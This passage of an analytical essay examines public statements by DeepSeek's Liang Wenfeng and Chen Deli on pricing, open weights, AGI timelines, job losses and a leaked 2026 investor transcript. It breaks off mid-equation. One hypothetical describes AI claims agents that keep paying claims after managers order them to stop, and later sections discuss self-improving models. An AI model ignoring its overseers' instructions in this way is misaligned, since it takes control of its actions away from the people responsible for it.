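DeepSeek's V2 model had started a price war that May, and Yu began by asking about it. Liang said the start-up Zhipu AI responded within five days but cut the price of only an entry-level product. ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, and other large companies followed. Liang said this surprised him. He said DeepSeek had set its prices slightly above cost, on the principle that it would neither sell at a loss nor make exorbitant profits. He believed the big companies had much higher costs and were losing money at the new prices.

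V2 was cheap to run mainly because of two design choices. The first concerned memory. A language model keeps a working record of the text it has read, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. V2 compressed this record with a method called multi-head latent attention (MLA), which according to 暗涌 needed only 5–13% of the memory of the usual method. The second choice was to make V2 a "mixture of experts", a model split into many small networks, only a few of which process each token. DeepSeek has since taken this much further with V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, at once, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *DeepSeek V4—almost on the frontier*.

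Liang said the price was low because research on the next generation of models had reduced costs and because he thought everyone should be able to afford AI. He said winning users was not the main purpose, though it may have been a secondary one. But DeepSeek could have charged several times as much and still undercut its rivals, since Meta's Llama 3 70B cost about seven times as much to run as V2. This makes his stated wish for affordable AI more credible, although the very low price was also good publicity for a little-known company.

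### AGI as the destination

Most Chinese developers at the time copied the structure of Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta published. Liang thought this was reasonable for a company that wanted to release products quickly. "But our destination is AGI", he said, and getting there required new structures that could produce more ability from limited resources. He later added that DeepSeek's main goal was to achieve AGI, not to sell cloud services.

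Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because their model structures and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. At that rate, a training run that took a leading foreign lab one month would take a Chinese lab with the same chips about four months. Liang said money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. The work that made V2 cheap was therefore also part of his plan for reaching AGI with fewer chips.

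Liang again did not define AGI. He mentioned research on making models more like humans, which fits the "human-like" intelligence he had described in 2023, but he gave no test for it.

Liang said AGI could take two, five or ten years, but would come in our lifetimes. The two-year mark passed in July 2026, and DeepSeek's staff still speak of AGI as something to come, as Gao did at Wuzhen that November. This doesn't refute Liang, who gave no probabilities and was only about 39 when he spoke, so "our lifetimes" could extend into the 2060s. His answer shows he was confident AGI would arrive, but it is too loose to be a forecast of when.

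### Mathematics, code and the other two bets

DeepSeek had no agreed roadmap to AGI, even internally, but Liang said it had bet on three directions: mathematics and code, multimodality (working with images and other media as well as text), and natural language itself. The bet on language follows from his 2023 conjecture that human thinking may be a process in language.

Liang called mathematics and code natural testing grounds for AGI and compared them to the board game Go. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from the results without a human teacher. Mathematics and code are similar because a computer can check much of the work, for instance by running code on test cases. A model can then make its own attempts and learn from the ones that pass.

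Suppose a model solves a certain problem one time in ten. If it makes 16 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

Training then makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely, and as the model improves, it can learn from harder problems. The problems have to be near the limit of its ability, because if every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. DeepSeek trained R1 partly this way and released it six months after the interview.

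The comparison with Go is limited because winning is the whole aim of the game, while code can pass every test and still contain a fault the tests missed. Many important questions, such as whether the unmarried woman in Xu Yingjin's test should marry, have no such check.

Liang was more tentative about this than the translations suggest. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that in these fields "high levels of intelligence can be self-taught", but in Chinese he said only that this may be possible (有可能). Nebula keeps that qualification, but it quotes him as saying that learning in the real human world "is also necessary for AGI", when he said that this and multimodality might be necessary. In the Chinese interview, he was betting on several approaches because he didn't know which would work.

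### Four arguments for open source

Yu asked how a company that gave away its inventions could protect itself from competitors, who would surely soon copy MLA. Liang gave four arguments, some of them later in the interview.

Liang argued that secrecy protects a company only temporarily when technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. Events soon supported him. Later in 2024, ChinaTalk reported in the introduction to its translation of the interview that DeepSeek's latest R1 model had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, although OpenAI had kept o1's methods secret. But a temporary lead can still be worth a great deal. Liang said that copying takes time and money, and that Nvidia's position remained strong although its graphics cards in theory held no secrets. His argument is also weaker for AGI than for V2, because a lead of a few months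 might grow instead of disappearing if AGI greatly sped up its owner's research.

Liang also said that DeepSeek's lasting asset was its team, because the staff gained know-how and built a culture that could innovate. V2's developers had all come from within China, and most were recent graduates or doctoral students. The team's importance explains how DeepSeek could publish its methods without losing its lasting asset. But a secretive company has a team too, so this is a reason to publish only if publishing helps to attract and keep good researchers.

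Liang then argued that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and gained respect. He said that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that open source was more a cultural act than a commercial one. ChinaTalk's translation, that open source and papers "do not cost us anything", is slightly too strong. The Chinese (没有失去什么) means that nothing is really lost, and preparing a release does take work.

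Liang's promise to stay open depended on DeepSeek's circumstances. Another company can download an open model and sell access to it without paying the developer. This mattered little while High-Flyer was paying for everything, but it matters more to a company with outside shareholders. By 2026 Liang was reportedly arguing that openness and profit could coexist (Reuters, *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, 2026).

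Liang also argued that a strong technical ecosystem should come first. He wanted DeepSeek to concentrate on basic models and research while other companies built products on them. He was also thinking of China's chip industry. He said Nvidia led because the whole Western technical community had worked on the same technology and could see where it was going, while many Chinese chips failed because their makers had only second-hand information.

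Of the four, this makes the strongest case for openness, because an ecosystem needs outsiders to know how the models work. Later events also fit it. Gordon (2026) reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that V4 had "full support" from Huawei's chips when it came out in April 2026. In December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips, which had already served large numbers of V4.1-Flash users. An analyst whom Cui 崔 (2026) interviewed for *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* expected other Chinese chip makers to benefit from DeepSeek's experience. He also noted that DeepSeek had not yet published some of the parts needed to run the complete service, such as the system that balances work between copies of the model.

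### The promise not to close

Yu pointed out that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had both moved from open to closed source, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. Liang replied, "We will not change to closed source". The original Chinese (我们不会闭源) is just as firm, and he attached no condition or end date.

Liang was more guarded in his next answer, saying that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money "in the short term". The funding rounds of 2026 therefore did not break a promise in the way that ending open releases would.

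It is less clear what the promise requires DeepSeek to publish. Liang did not say whether it covered every model, or how soon after launch the weights would be released. ChinaTalk wrote in its introduction that DeepSeek "has committed to open sourcing all of its models", which is more than Liang said in the interview. A company could publish many models, keep its best one private and still claim that it had not gone closed-source.

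The reason he gave also leaves some doubt. He said it was more important to have a strong ecosystem first (先), which could mean that the ecosystem has priority over profit or that it has to be built before something else. If he meant the second, DeepSeek would have less reason to stay open once the ecosystem existed.

DeepSeek kept to the generous reading of its promise with its main models for the next two years. It released the V4 preview under the MIT licence in April 2026. In August it first offered the updated V4-Pro only as an online service. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, initially could not confirm that DeepSeek would release the weights, but then updated his post to report that they were available.

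### Affordable AI, an efficient society and China's contribution

Besides discussing affordable AI, Liang gave a general test for whether something was worth doing. He said he often asked whether it could make society run more efficiently, and whether a company could find a place in the production chain that suited its strengths. He considered it justified if the end result was a more efficient society.

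Efficiency is a limited guide to what AI should do, because it doesn't determine who benefits. A factory that replaces its night shift with software becomes more efficient whether the owner keeps the savings or shares them with the workers.

Liang expected a few specialised companies to supply basic models and many others to build on them to meet society's varied needs. An employer's personnel software and a trade union's advice service could then both run on DeepSeek's weights, and their developers would decide much of what each did for its users. This resembles the part of Chen's proposal that lets users choose values. Liang did not say what DeepSeek should build into the model for everyone.

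Liang argued that as China's economy developed, the country should contribute to innovation instead of free riding. Chinese companies, he said, had waited for better hardware every 18 months as if Moore's law (the regular improvement of computer chips) were a fact of nature. They were now treating AI's scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, the same way. Liang pointed out that generations of engineers in Western-led technical communities had created this progress. He thought the real gap was between originality and imitation, not the year or two that people often said Chinese AI was behind.

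Liang included himself in the criticism. Fortune quoted him as saying that "[China's tech industry]" had only emphasised making money for thirty years, but in the original Chinese he said "we" (我们).

Liang's national ambition was fairly cooperative. He wanted China to add to a common body of knowledge that others had built, and he did not talk about defeating the United States. Whenever DeepSeek publishes something useful, it therefore serves both the national and the universal aim. For example, a start-up in Nairobi that downloads an efficient model can offer a cheaper service, and China gets credit for the invention. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, DeepSeek states only the universal aim, which it calls "technological inclusivity".

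The aims could conflict if DeepSeek built a model much better than anyone else's. Publishing it would help users everywhere, but it would also give the technology to American companies and the US government. Officials in Beijing who saw AI as a race might prefer to keep it in China. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found that government support had contributed substantially to the success of China's open-weight models, and warned that it was not guaranteed to continue. If the government withdrew its support and banned open-weight releases, people abroad might lose cheap access while Chinese users kept it.

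Chips could cause a smaller conflict, because engineers who spend time making models run well on Huawei hardware have less time for the chips most people abroad use. Yu didn't ask which aim would come first in such cases, and Liang didn't say.

### Weights that can't be recalled

The standard objection to open weights is that a developer can't take them back. Suppose that three months after a release, researchers discover that a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer could withdraw the model if it had kept the weights private, but if it has published them, it can only fix later versions, and people who have the old one can go on using it.

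A developer that waits can still publish the model later, but publishing can't be reversed. When the harm could be very large, this is a reason to wait even if the model is probably safe.

The objection is weaker when people can already download an equally capable model, because releasing another adds little danger. Open weights also have safety benefits. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) listed some that DeepSeek itself now cites, including that outsiders can inspect a model's behaviour and that defenders against cyberattacks can run it on their own machines. The objection is strongest for a model that is more capable than all the others, and a company trying to reach AGI before long hopes to build one.

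Liang did not address any of this. None of his four arguments concerns safety, and when he said that nothing was lost by publishing, he was considering only DeepSeek's losses. He could have extended his point about secrecy and argued that withholding weights only delays misuse, because other developers will soon reach the same level anyway. That answer would have been serious but incomplete, since even a short delay gives software companies time to fix weaknesses and governments time to prepare.

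Yu did not ask about misuse, so Liang's silence on it is again only weak evidence of what he thought. It is somewhat stronger evidence than his silence in 2023, because this time she asked him directly whether DeepSeek would stop being open, and danger is one of the obvious reasons a developer might stop. He also said that anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster at any time without approval. That rule covered experiments rather than releases, but he mentioned no separate check on risk.

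Taken literally, Liang's two main statements commit DeepSeek to building AGI and then letting anyone download it. He may not have meant this, since the model under discussion was V2 and nobody asked him whether DeepSeek would release AGI. DeepSeek addressed the question in the risk policy it posted in December 2026. Liu 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reported that the company still intended to publish weights, but would do so for models at the global frontier in a dangerous field only if its analysis showed a sufficient margin of safety. Liang's 2024 promise was unconditional, and he had not mentioned this reason for limiting it in the interview.

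## Chen Deli at Wuzhen in November 2025: a warning about jobs and society

On 7 November 2025, Chen Deli told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and that this would greatly strain society. He represented DeepSeek on a panel of six Hangzhou companies. Liang had not raised any danger from AI in his two interviews. Chen raised the danger of unemployment on his own initiative, but none of the press reports describes him mentioning misuse or loss of control.

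### The panel and the question

Chinese media call the six companies Hangzhou's "six little dragons". Besides DeepSeek, they are the robot makers Unitree and Deep Robotics, the brain–computer interface company BrainCo, the game studio Game Science and the design software company Manycore Tech. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, moderated. The other five companies sent their founders, but Liang sent Chen, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025).

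Reuters called this DeepSeek's first public appearance in almost a year, which is slightly overstated. Tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Job Losses, Calls for Public Whistle-blowers* (2025) noted that Wu Shaoqing, the company's head of AI governance, had joined a panel on AI ethics in Hangzhou earlier in 2025. Wu's panel attracted far less attention.

According to a Reuters report reprinted by the South African news site TechCentral, the question to Chen was about the company's success around the world and what its openness could do to help AI advance. Most company representatives would have used such a friendly question to promote their products. Chen instead warned about jobs, which is fairly good evidence that the subject mattered to him.

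### The forecast

Chen said that for the next three to five years, people and AI would be in a "honeymoon period", when AI could not yet complete tasks independently and people used it to get more done. In five to ten years, AI would begin to replace people in some jobs. In ten to twenty years, it might replace them in most jobs, and the social order could become unstable.

The reports agree on this outline but differ on the details. The table compares the accounts from Reuters, Geopolitechs, TMTPost (*DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*) and QbitAI. QbitAI's Chinese quotations appear in Tech Buzz China's 2026 profile of Chen, *CHEN Deli (陈德立)*.

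| Report | Near term | 5 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, in TechCentral | Great aid to people; no dates | AI does some of people's work | AI takes over "the rest of work" |
| TMTPost | Great aid to people; no dates | AI does some of people's work | AI takes over most human work |
| Geopolitechs | Honeymoon of 3 to 5 years | AI replaces certain jobs | Replacement may become widespread |
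| QbitAI, in Tech Buzz China | Honeymoon of 3 to 5 years | No quotation | AI may replace the vast majority of jobs |

The largest difference is in the last column, where "the rest of work" would leave people with nothing to do and "most" would leave them with something. The Reuters text in RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) puts the next two words, "humans perform", in square brackets, so an editor or reporter was filling out a rough quotation. The safest reading is "the vast majority", which is what QbitAI's Chinese text has (绝大多数) and what tech360.tv, summarising the South China Morning Post, also quotes Chen as saying.

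TMTPost's version adds little to the Reuters report. It puts the panel on a Thursday, though 7 November was a Friday, and it presents several of Reuters' paraphrases as direct quotes from Chen. The writer probably reworked the Reuters story.

Some headlines also put the job losses earlier than Chen did. The body of Business Insider's *DeepSeek researcher warns AI could wipe out jobs in 10 years* (2025) gives 10 to 20 years for the loss of most jobs, but the article's summary says this could happen "in the next decade". In Chen's forecast, only some jobs would be lost by then.

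The reports also differ in tone. Reuters quoted Chen as "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its possible effect on society, and described him as pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity. QbitAI's Chinese report quoted him more cautiously, as saying that AI may (可能) have a negative effect on society in the long term (长期). Tech Buzz China dates the QbitAI quotations to 15 November, eight days after the panel, so QbitAI may have tidied them. Even so, the English report is not enough to conclude that Chen thought the harm was certain.

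Chen also restated that AGI had been DeepSeek's fundamental goal from the start. He added that one could even say the mark of success for the AI revolution is that "it replaces the vast majority of human jobs". Liang had not said this, and in 2023 had described AGI as human-like intelligence. Chen's test is economic and much closer to OpenAI's definition. By that test, the AI revolution would have succeeded if it caused the job losses he was warning about.

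### Why new jobs might not replace the old

Earlier industrial revolutions destroyed many jobs, but people found others. Chen argued that AI might be different. In Geopolitechs' account, he said that people directed the tools they invented in the past, whereas AI could become an independent intelligence and surpass people. It might therefore replace human labour without creating enough new work.

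Economists usually reply that the amount of work to be done isn't fixed. When a machine makes something cheaper, customers can buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and both create demand for workers. Suppose an architect needs ten hours to draw up plans for a house extension, and software cuts this to five. If the lower price leads three times as many homeowners to order plans, architects will spend 15 hours on them for every ten they spent before.

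This reply assumes that people will do much of the new work. A power loom couldn't serve in the shops or teach in the schools that a richer country opened, so people did. If AI can learn a new job as quickly as a person can, and do it for less, firms may give it the new jobs as well as the old ones. This is the strongest version of Chen's argument, and it holds even if AI isn't an independent subject, because a system with no aims of its own could have the same effect if it was cheap and capable enough.

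Economists can answer that people would still find work even if AI did everything better, because computing power is limited and firms would use it where it was most valuable. But that work might not pay a decent wage. If AI can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $2, few firms will pay a bookkeeper much more than $2 an hour.

The forecast also depends on robots, since much human work is physical, and the robot makers on the panel were less sure about that part. Wang Xingxing of Unitree was optimistic about humanoid robots but said that robotics still had bottlenecks in data and model design. Zhu Qiuguo of Deep Robotics said it was an open question whether robotic hands could manage long and unpredictable tasks. If they can't, AI could replace most office workers by 2045 while plumbers and nurses remain in demand.

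Liu Qiangdong, the founder of the online retailer JD.com, was more hopeful at the same conference. In the version of his speech printed in the Zhejiang Daily alongside Wang (2025), he said automation did not conflict with employment and would create many new jobs. Couriers, for example, could learn to monitor and repair delivery drones after simple training. But he also thought employees might one day work only one day, or even one hour, a week. Everyone could keep a job on those terms only if employers paid nearly a full wage for an hour's work. If staff worked 40-hour weeks instead, employers would need only about one worker for every 40 they have now. Liu and Chen may therefore have expected a similar fall in the need for labour and disagreed mainly about who would gain from it.

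Wilkins (2026) reported in *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs* that mass unemployment had not appeared by December 2026, though the US labour market showed signs of strain. This doesn't settle whether Chen is right. The absence of mass unemployment hardly counts against him, because he expected the honeymoon to last until at least 2028.

Liu Shengyu, a colleague of Chen's who wrote a central piece of the code that runs DeepSeek's V4.1 model on its chips, said in September 2026 that AI would probably match him at this work within six months to a year. He expected to have to change his occupation but not to become unemployed, according to Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year* (2026). He might instead direct AI agents, split up tasks for them and take responsibility for the result. That expectation fits the economists'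 reply better than Chen's warning. But Liu also thought that AI might be able to improve itself within one to three years, and a system that could do that might not need him to direct it for long.

### Evangelists, whistle-blowers and guardians

Chen gave technology companies a different role in each period. During the honeymoon period, he said, they should be "evangelists" who make AI accessible to everyone. Digitimes' *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* links this to DeepSeek's commitment to open source, so this part of his answer did address the question.

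Chen said that when jobs begin to disappear, companies should become "whistle-blowers" and tell the public which jobs are at risk and which skills are losing their value. Digitimes' word, "forewarners", is clumsier but more accurate, because in English a whistle-blower usually exposes wrongdoing by an employer.

A developer could do this fairly well by testing each new model on the tasks that make up a job, such as checking an invoice or answering a patient's question about a bill, and publishing the results before releasing the model. A student choosing between accounting and nursing would then have better information. But DeepSeek would not know about every use of its models, because companies that download the weights don't have to tell it what they use them for. A list of the jobs a model can do would also advertise the model to employers who want to cut their wage bill. None of the reports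 mentions a promise by Chen that DeepSeek would publish such a list.

Business Insider quotes Chen as saying that in the last period companies should be "guardians of humanity", who at the very least protect human safety and then help to reshape the order of society. Reuters used "defender" and Digitimes "protectors". The original Chinese word is probably 守护者 (*shouhuzhe*), an ordinary term for someone who watches over and protects others. It is gentler than "defender" and doesn't imply legal authority over the people being protected, as "guardian" can in English.

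The role drew the sharpest criticism. TechRadar's *An AI executive's dire warnings about the future are chilling* said Chen was right to raise the alarm but objected that profit-driven companies should not design the society that follows. It argued that a company has little reason to prevent a harm when doing so would damage its business. It called for governments, independent researchers and civil society to write binding rules instead.

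This is a good objection to companies taking charge, but Chen may have meant something more modest. "Helping to" reshape society could mean paying taxes for a retraining fund, advising ministries or holding back a product while a town adjusts. Wilkins reported that the former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee has proposed that governments tax AI labs to support and retrain displaced workers. Governments would make the decisions under that plan. Chen's short remarks are compatible with it, but also with companies deciding for themselves.

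Open weights make the guardian role harder, because DeepSeek could not recall a model that was putting too many people out of work. A company that released its weights as an evangelist in the first period would have given up much of its power to act as a guardian in the third.

Chen said slowing AI development was unrealistic because everyone was trying to profit from it. A few weeks earlier, hundreds of experts and public figures had signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Chen's argument explains why competing companies won't stop on their own, but it is weaker against a rule that binds all of them. It also applies less to DeepSeek than to its rivals, because High-Flyer was still paying for DeepSeek's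 research at the time and Liang said profit was not the aim.

Governments can also slow the use of AI without slowing its development. On 23 October 2026 China's State Council told local governments to be prudent about the scope, intensity and pace of AI deployment in labour-intensive industries. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) said that no body of that rank had made such a clear call before, though the policy as a whole still strongly favoured spreading the technology.

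### Obedient AI can still put people out of work

Chen's warning is about harm that AI can cause without misuse or loss of control. Suppose an insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI agents. The staff lose their jobs, even though nobody has broken the law and the agents have obeyed every instruction. It would be misuse if a fraudster used the same model to forge claims, and loss of control if the agents kept paying claims after the managers told them to stop.

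The remedies differ too. Training the agents to follow instructions more reliably would reduce the risk of losing control of them, but it would also make the staff easier to replace, because managers could trust the agents with more of the work. Unemployment on this scale is mostly a matter for taxes, labour law and education. Chen's 2024 proposal for shared core values would do little about it either, unless those values included a duty not to replace workers, which few people would accept.

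At Wuzhen, Chen said that AI could become an independent subject of intelligence that surpassed people, and that companies should protect human safety. In Geopolitechs' account, the first remark leads directly to his point about jobs and the second follows from the widespread loss of work, though someone worried about rogue AI might also say both. The press printed only some of what he said, so he may have said more about control on stage.

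### Whose view it was

Liang had sent Chen to speak, and the three periods with their matching roles sound prepared. His colleagues may well have known what he would say. He was clearly speaking for DeepSeek when he described AGI as the company's goal and its long-term focus as a strength.

The warning itself is more likely to have been his own view. He gave his overall judgement in the first person, and the reports don't show him attributing the forecast to DeepSeek. The warning is also hard to reconcile with Liang's July 2024 statement that a thing was worth doing if it made society more efficient. Replacing most workers with cheaper software would pass that test, but it is what worried Chen. Readers can fairly conclude no more about DeepSeek than that it was willing to let its representative say this in public.

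Chen was confident that AI would become very capable and wanted DeepSeek to build AGI, but he was pessimistic about what would happen to society afterwards. QbitAI called him an AGI pessimist, which fits only his view of the effects on society.

Others asked what the Chinese government would make of the remarks. The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, thought the warning worth listening to, especially because it touched on a topic Beijing had spent years trying to bury. Gizmodo's *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively*, by contrast, said Chen sounded like "the literal party line" and noted that Xi Jinping had recently called for a global body to govern AI.

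Thorbecke's reading fits the circumstances better. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* reported that in August 2025 the State Council had set a target for AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70% of society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A forecast that AI would take most jobs was awkward for a government with that target, and youth unemployment had already been high since the pandemic. Xi had also proposed that governments oversee AI together, whereas Chen said companies should protect society. Farquharson found that even in 2026, state media commentators were often strikingly confident that society could cope with the effects of AI, and stressed retraining over protecting existing jobs.

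The official position moved closer to Chen's. By June 2026, *China Is Planning for AI's Job Shock. America Isn't* (Thorbecke, 2026) was describing a government that had recognized the danger and was trying to avert a political problem without slowing AI down. There is no sign that Chen's remarks caused this. Rising anxiety about work is a likelier reason. According to Semafor, more than 200 million people in China depend on flexible employment that AI was already making less secure.

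## Liang Wenfeng's May 2026 investor meeting: the planned route to AGI

In May 2026, while DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, Liang met investors online for almost four hours. According to a transcript that spread across the Chinese internet in July, he expected agents to lead to models that learn continually, then to models that build their own successors, and finally to robots. He said nobody had yet found a working method for continual learning. He did not mention any danger from AI, and no investor asked about one.

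### How reliable the transcript is

The text circulated as a 42-page PDF. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, reported that its notes give the source as a recording called "deepseek 0520.m4a", 3 hours and 44 minutes long, and say the text was compiled on 16 July. 姚 searched online for the recording and found no trace of it. Huxiu had not heard it either, and warned readers that speech-recognition software had produced the text, an AI had tidied it, and nobody had marked who was speaking.

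The full version on Gelonghui, a Chinese investment site, labels the speakers, so an editor must have added the labels afterwards. It also has asterisks where Huxiu prints the name of a rival, Zhipu. The labels are mostly easy to check from the context, but the wording has passed through two programs and at least one editor.

There is good evidence that the meeting took place and that the text broadly reflects it. Besides the investor that vouched for the content to National Business Daily, three reports from before the leak are consistent with it. 姚 cited a Bloomberg Law article of 22 May, two days after the date in the file's name, in which unnamed sources said Liang had reaffirmed open source and AGI to investors. In June, the South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* quoted a source who said Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI at an online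 meeting the month before. The same month, *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) described a "four-hour meeting" that was already something of a legend among investors.

These reports support the main message, but not the exact words. On 22 July the outlet elsewhere, which had first published Liu's account, printed 52 remarks that closely match the transcript in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). The outlet said it had gathered them from several sources, but the PDF was already spreading, so the remarks may not be independent of the PDF.

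Many readers believed the text because it sounded like Liang. Yao gave a good reason for caution, which is that Liang's two long interviews had made his way of talking familiar and so easy to imitate. The less polished passages are more convincing than the style. Liang's video drops out, the host calls a five-minute break, and an investor has to repeat a question because Liang has forgotten it. A forger could have invented these details but would have had little reason to.

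Liang's reported reaction also suggests that the transcript is genuine. On 25 July, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* said he was reportedly furious and had also pushed back plans for a stock market listing. A forgery might have angered him too, but he could have denied it. The round went ahead in October. Late that month, EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) still described the transcript as officially unconfirmed.

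Journalists focused on different parts of the transcript. According to Fan and Li, Chinese outlets including Yicai reported Liang's remarks on Nvidia chips and China's lag behind the United States. 李 and 温 began their summary with Liang's philosophy of "restraint", which *Low profile, high AI ambition* (Feng, 2026) also stressed. *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Li, 2026) emphasised his lack of interest in building a consumer platform. ChinaTalk was unusual in noticing that he had said nothing about danger.

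### The staircase

Liang compared AI development to a staircase in which each step rests on the one below. He said agents need chain-of-thought reasoning, which needs a language model.

| Step | What it adds | Where it stood in May 2026, according to Liang |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | The model works through a problem in writing before answering | The step of 2025; near its limit |
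| Agents | The model carries out tasks with many stages | The step of 2026; under way |
| Continual learning | The model goes on learning after its training | No working method anywhere |
| Self-iteration | The model develops its own next version | Expected to follow, gradually |
| Embodied AI | Robots do housework and care for old people | Last |

Liang said each technique improves for a while and then reaches a limit. Chain-of-thought models had overtaken the best people at olympiad mathematics and programming but had not become AGI. He expected agents to reach a limit too. They would solve every problem within their reach but still be unable to replace an employee.

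Liang left several popular subjects out of his planned route to AGI. DeepSeek would not work on video generation or 3D, which he thought had little to do with intelligence, and he saw no need at this stage for "world models" (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave). Multimodality had been one of his three bets on AGI in 2024, but he now called it a component, like search, that DeepSeek would build because products needed it.

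### Continual learning

Liang said AI already did better than people when it had a clear description of the problem, complete instructions and all the relevant background. In an office, he said, it almost never has all of that. A new employee spends about two months getting to know the company, and after that a manager can say "call Xiao Wang over". An AI would need to be told who Xiao Wang is, what his job is, where he sits and how to reach him. Nobody can write down every detail like this, so the AI can't replace the employee.

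This is difficult for a language model because its weights stay fixed after training. The model can read notes about the company before each task, but it doesn't learn from them as the employee does, and it can read only a limited amount at once. An employee who hears and reads 30,000 words a day would take in 1.2 million words over 40 working days, more than V4 can read at once. Continuing to train the weights on each day's events would avoid the limit, but training on new material tends to damage what the model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

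Liang told an investor that continual learning was a problem that might need many techniques, not a single technology. He said DeepSeek had many promising ideas but had not got any of them to work, and neither had anyone else. He called the research a "lucky dip", in the translation by Momentum Works, a firm that follows Asia's digital economy. He said that anyone could try and that the research used few chips, but he couldn't say whether success depended on talent or something else.

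This makes the roadmap much less certain than the staircase suggests. Liang was sure that the obstacle could be overcome and that it would only take time, but his evidence was that earlier obstacles had been overcome. When an investor asked how long AGI would take, he gave no date, though in 2024 he had given a range of years. He expected Chinese models to match foreign ones within a year or two, perhaps even in 2026, but said this would still not be AGI, which would at least have to learn continually.

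Liang named data as a nearer bottleneck. He said about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling training data, because good labelling cost as much in China as in America and DeepSeek could not afford to buy enough. An investor asked whether dependence on human data would limit AI to what people already know. Liang thought it would not, and cited AlphaGo, the Go program that played a move no human had seen before. Like his 2024 comparison with Go, this example may not carry over to work that no program can score.

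### Why robots come last

Liang favored this order because it saved effort. Each step would need only a little that was new, and later steps could use the technology from earlier ones. He said building robots first would be exhausting, but if models could already improve themselves, they would do the work on robots and DeepSeek's staff would hardly need to. He joked more than once that nobody would have to work overtime on this route.

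He still thought robots would probably be the final stage. He said ordinary people need food, clothes, housing and transport, which a computer can't supply directly. To meet the need for human labour, AI will have to act in the physical world.

The transcript is probably wrong in an important passage. An investor asks whether DeepSeek will "also" work on general intelligence after solving continual learning, which is a strange question for a company whose only stated goal is general intelligence. Liang replies that continual learning would make "general intelligence" (通用智能) easy, and that building it by hand now would be tiring and labour-intensive. He had said almost the same about *embodied* intelligence (具身智能) an hour or two earlier, and the software or an editor very likely substituted one term for the other. Momentum Works translated the passage as it stood, so in English Liang appears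 to promise that AGI will be easy once models can learn, when he more likely meant that robots would be easy.

One investor questioned the order of Liang's steps, pointing out that evolution took billions of years to develop bodies and perhaps a hundred thousand to develop language, so AI might need to master the physical world sooner or later. Liang agreed that it would, but only at the end. His plan fails if a model needs experience of the physical world to learn continually, because he put continual learning next and the physical world last. He acknowledged that other people had different roadmaps, said none of them was right or wrong, and explained that DeepSeek had picked the one it found easiest.

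### Models that are useful to DeepSeek first

Liang said that many people at DeepSeek had come to hold an odd view, that the first goal for their models was "not that everyone finds them useful, but that we find them useful". A model that helped DeepSeek's own staff would speed up work on the next version, which would help them more, and this was the fastest way to AGI. Such a model would probably be useful to other people too.

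The remark is about the order of work, though it sounds selfish out of context. Building better tools before starting a customer's job is still part of doing that job. Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek wanted everyone to be able to afford its models.

The priority can still affect users. If DeepSeek could spend a month of its best researchers' time either on code for training runs or on how the model answers patients' questions about medicines, the code would come first under Liang's rule. He did put coding agents ahead of agents for doctors and finance, although the reason he gave was that a coding agent can do many other things.

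Liang came close to defining AGI as a model that could help develop its next version. Leaving robots aside, he said, that was what DeepSeek wanted from AGI. This test is narrower than the human-like intelligence he had spoken of in 2023 or Chen's 2025 test, the replacement of most jobs. It is also too loose as stated, because Liang said DeepSeek's models were already very useful to its developers, though only when working alongside people. He presumably meant a model that could do most of the work on its own.

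### A gradual change that speeds up

Liang used the word "singularity" (奇点) for the point at which a model can develop its successor, but then withdrew the term. He said early prophets had expected a single moment, but the process would be continuous and perhaps fairly long. When an investor asked whether this meant there was no critical point, he said there was none, but that progress would not be linear, because AI can speed up research on AI.

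A simple model shows how both can be true. Let *A* be the level of AI and suppose it improves at the rate

*dA*/*dt* = *c* · *A*ᵖ

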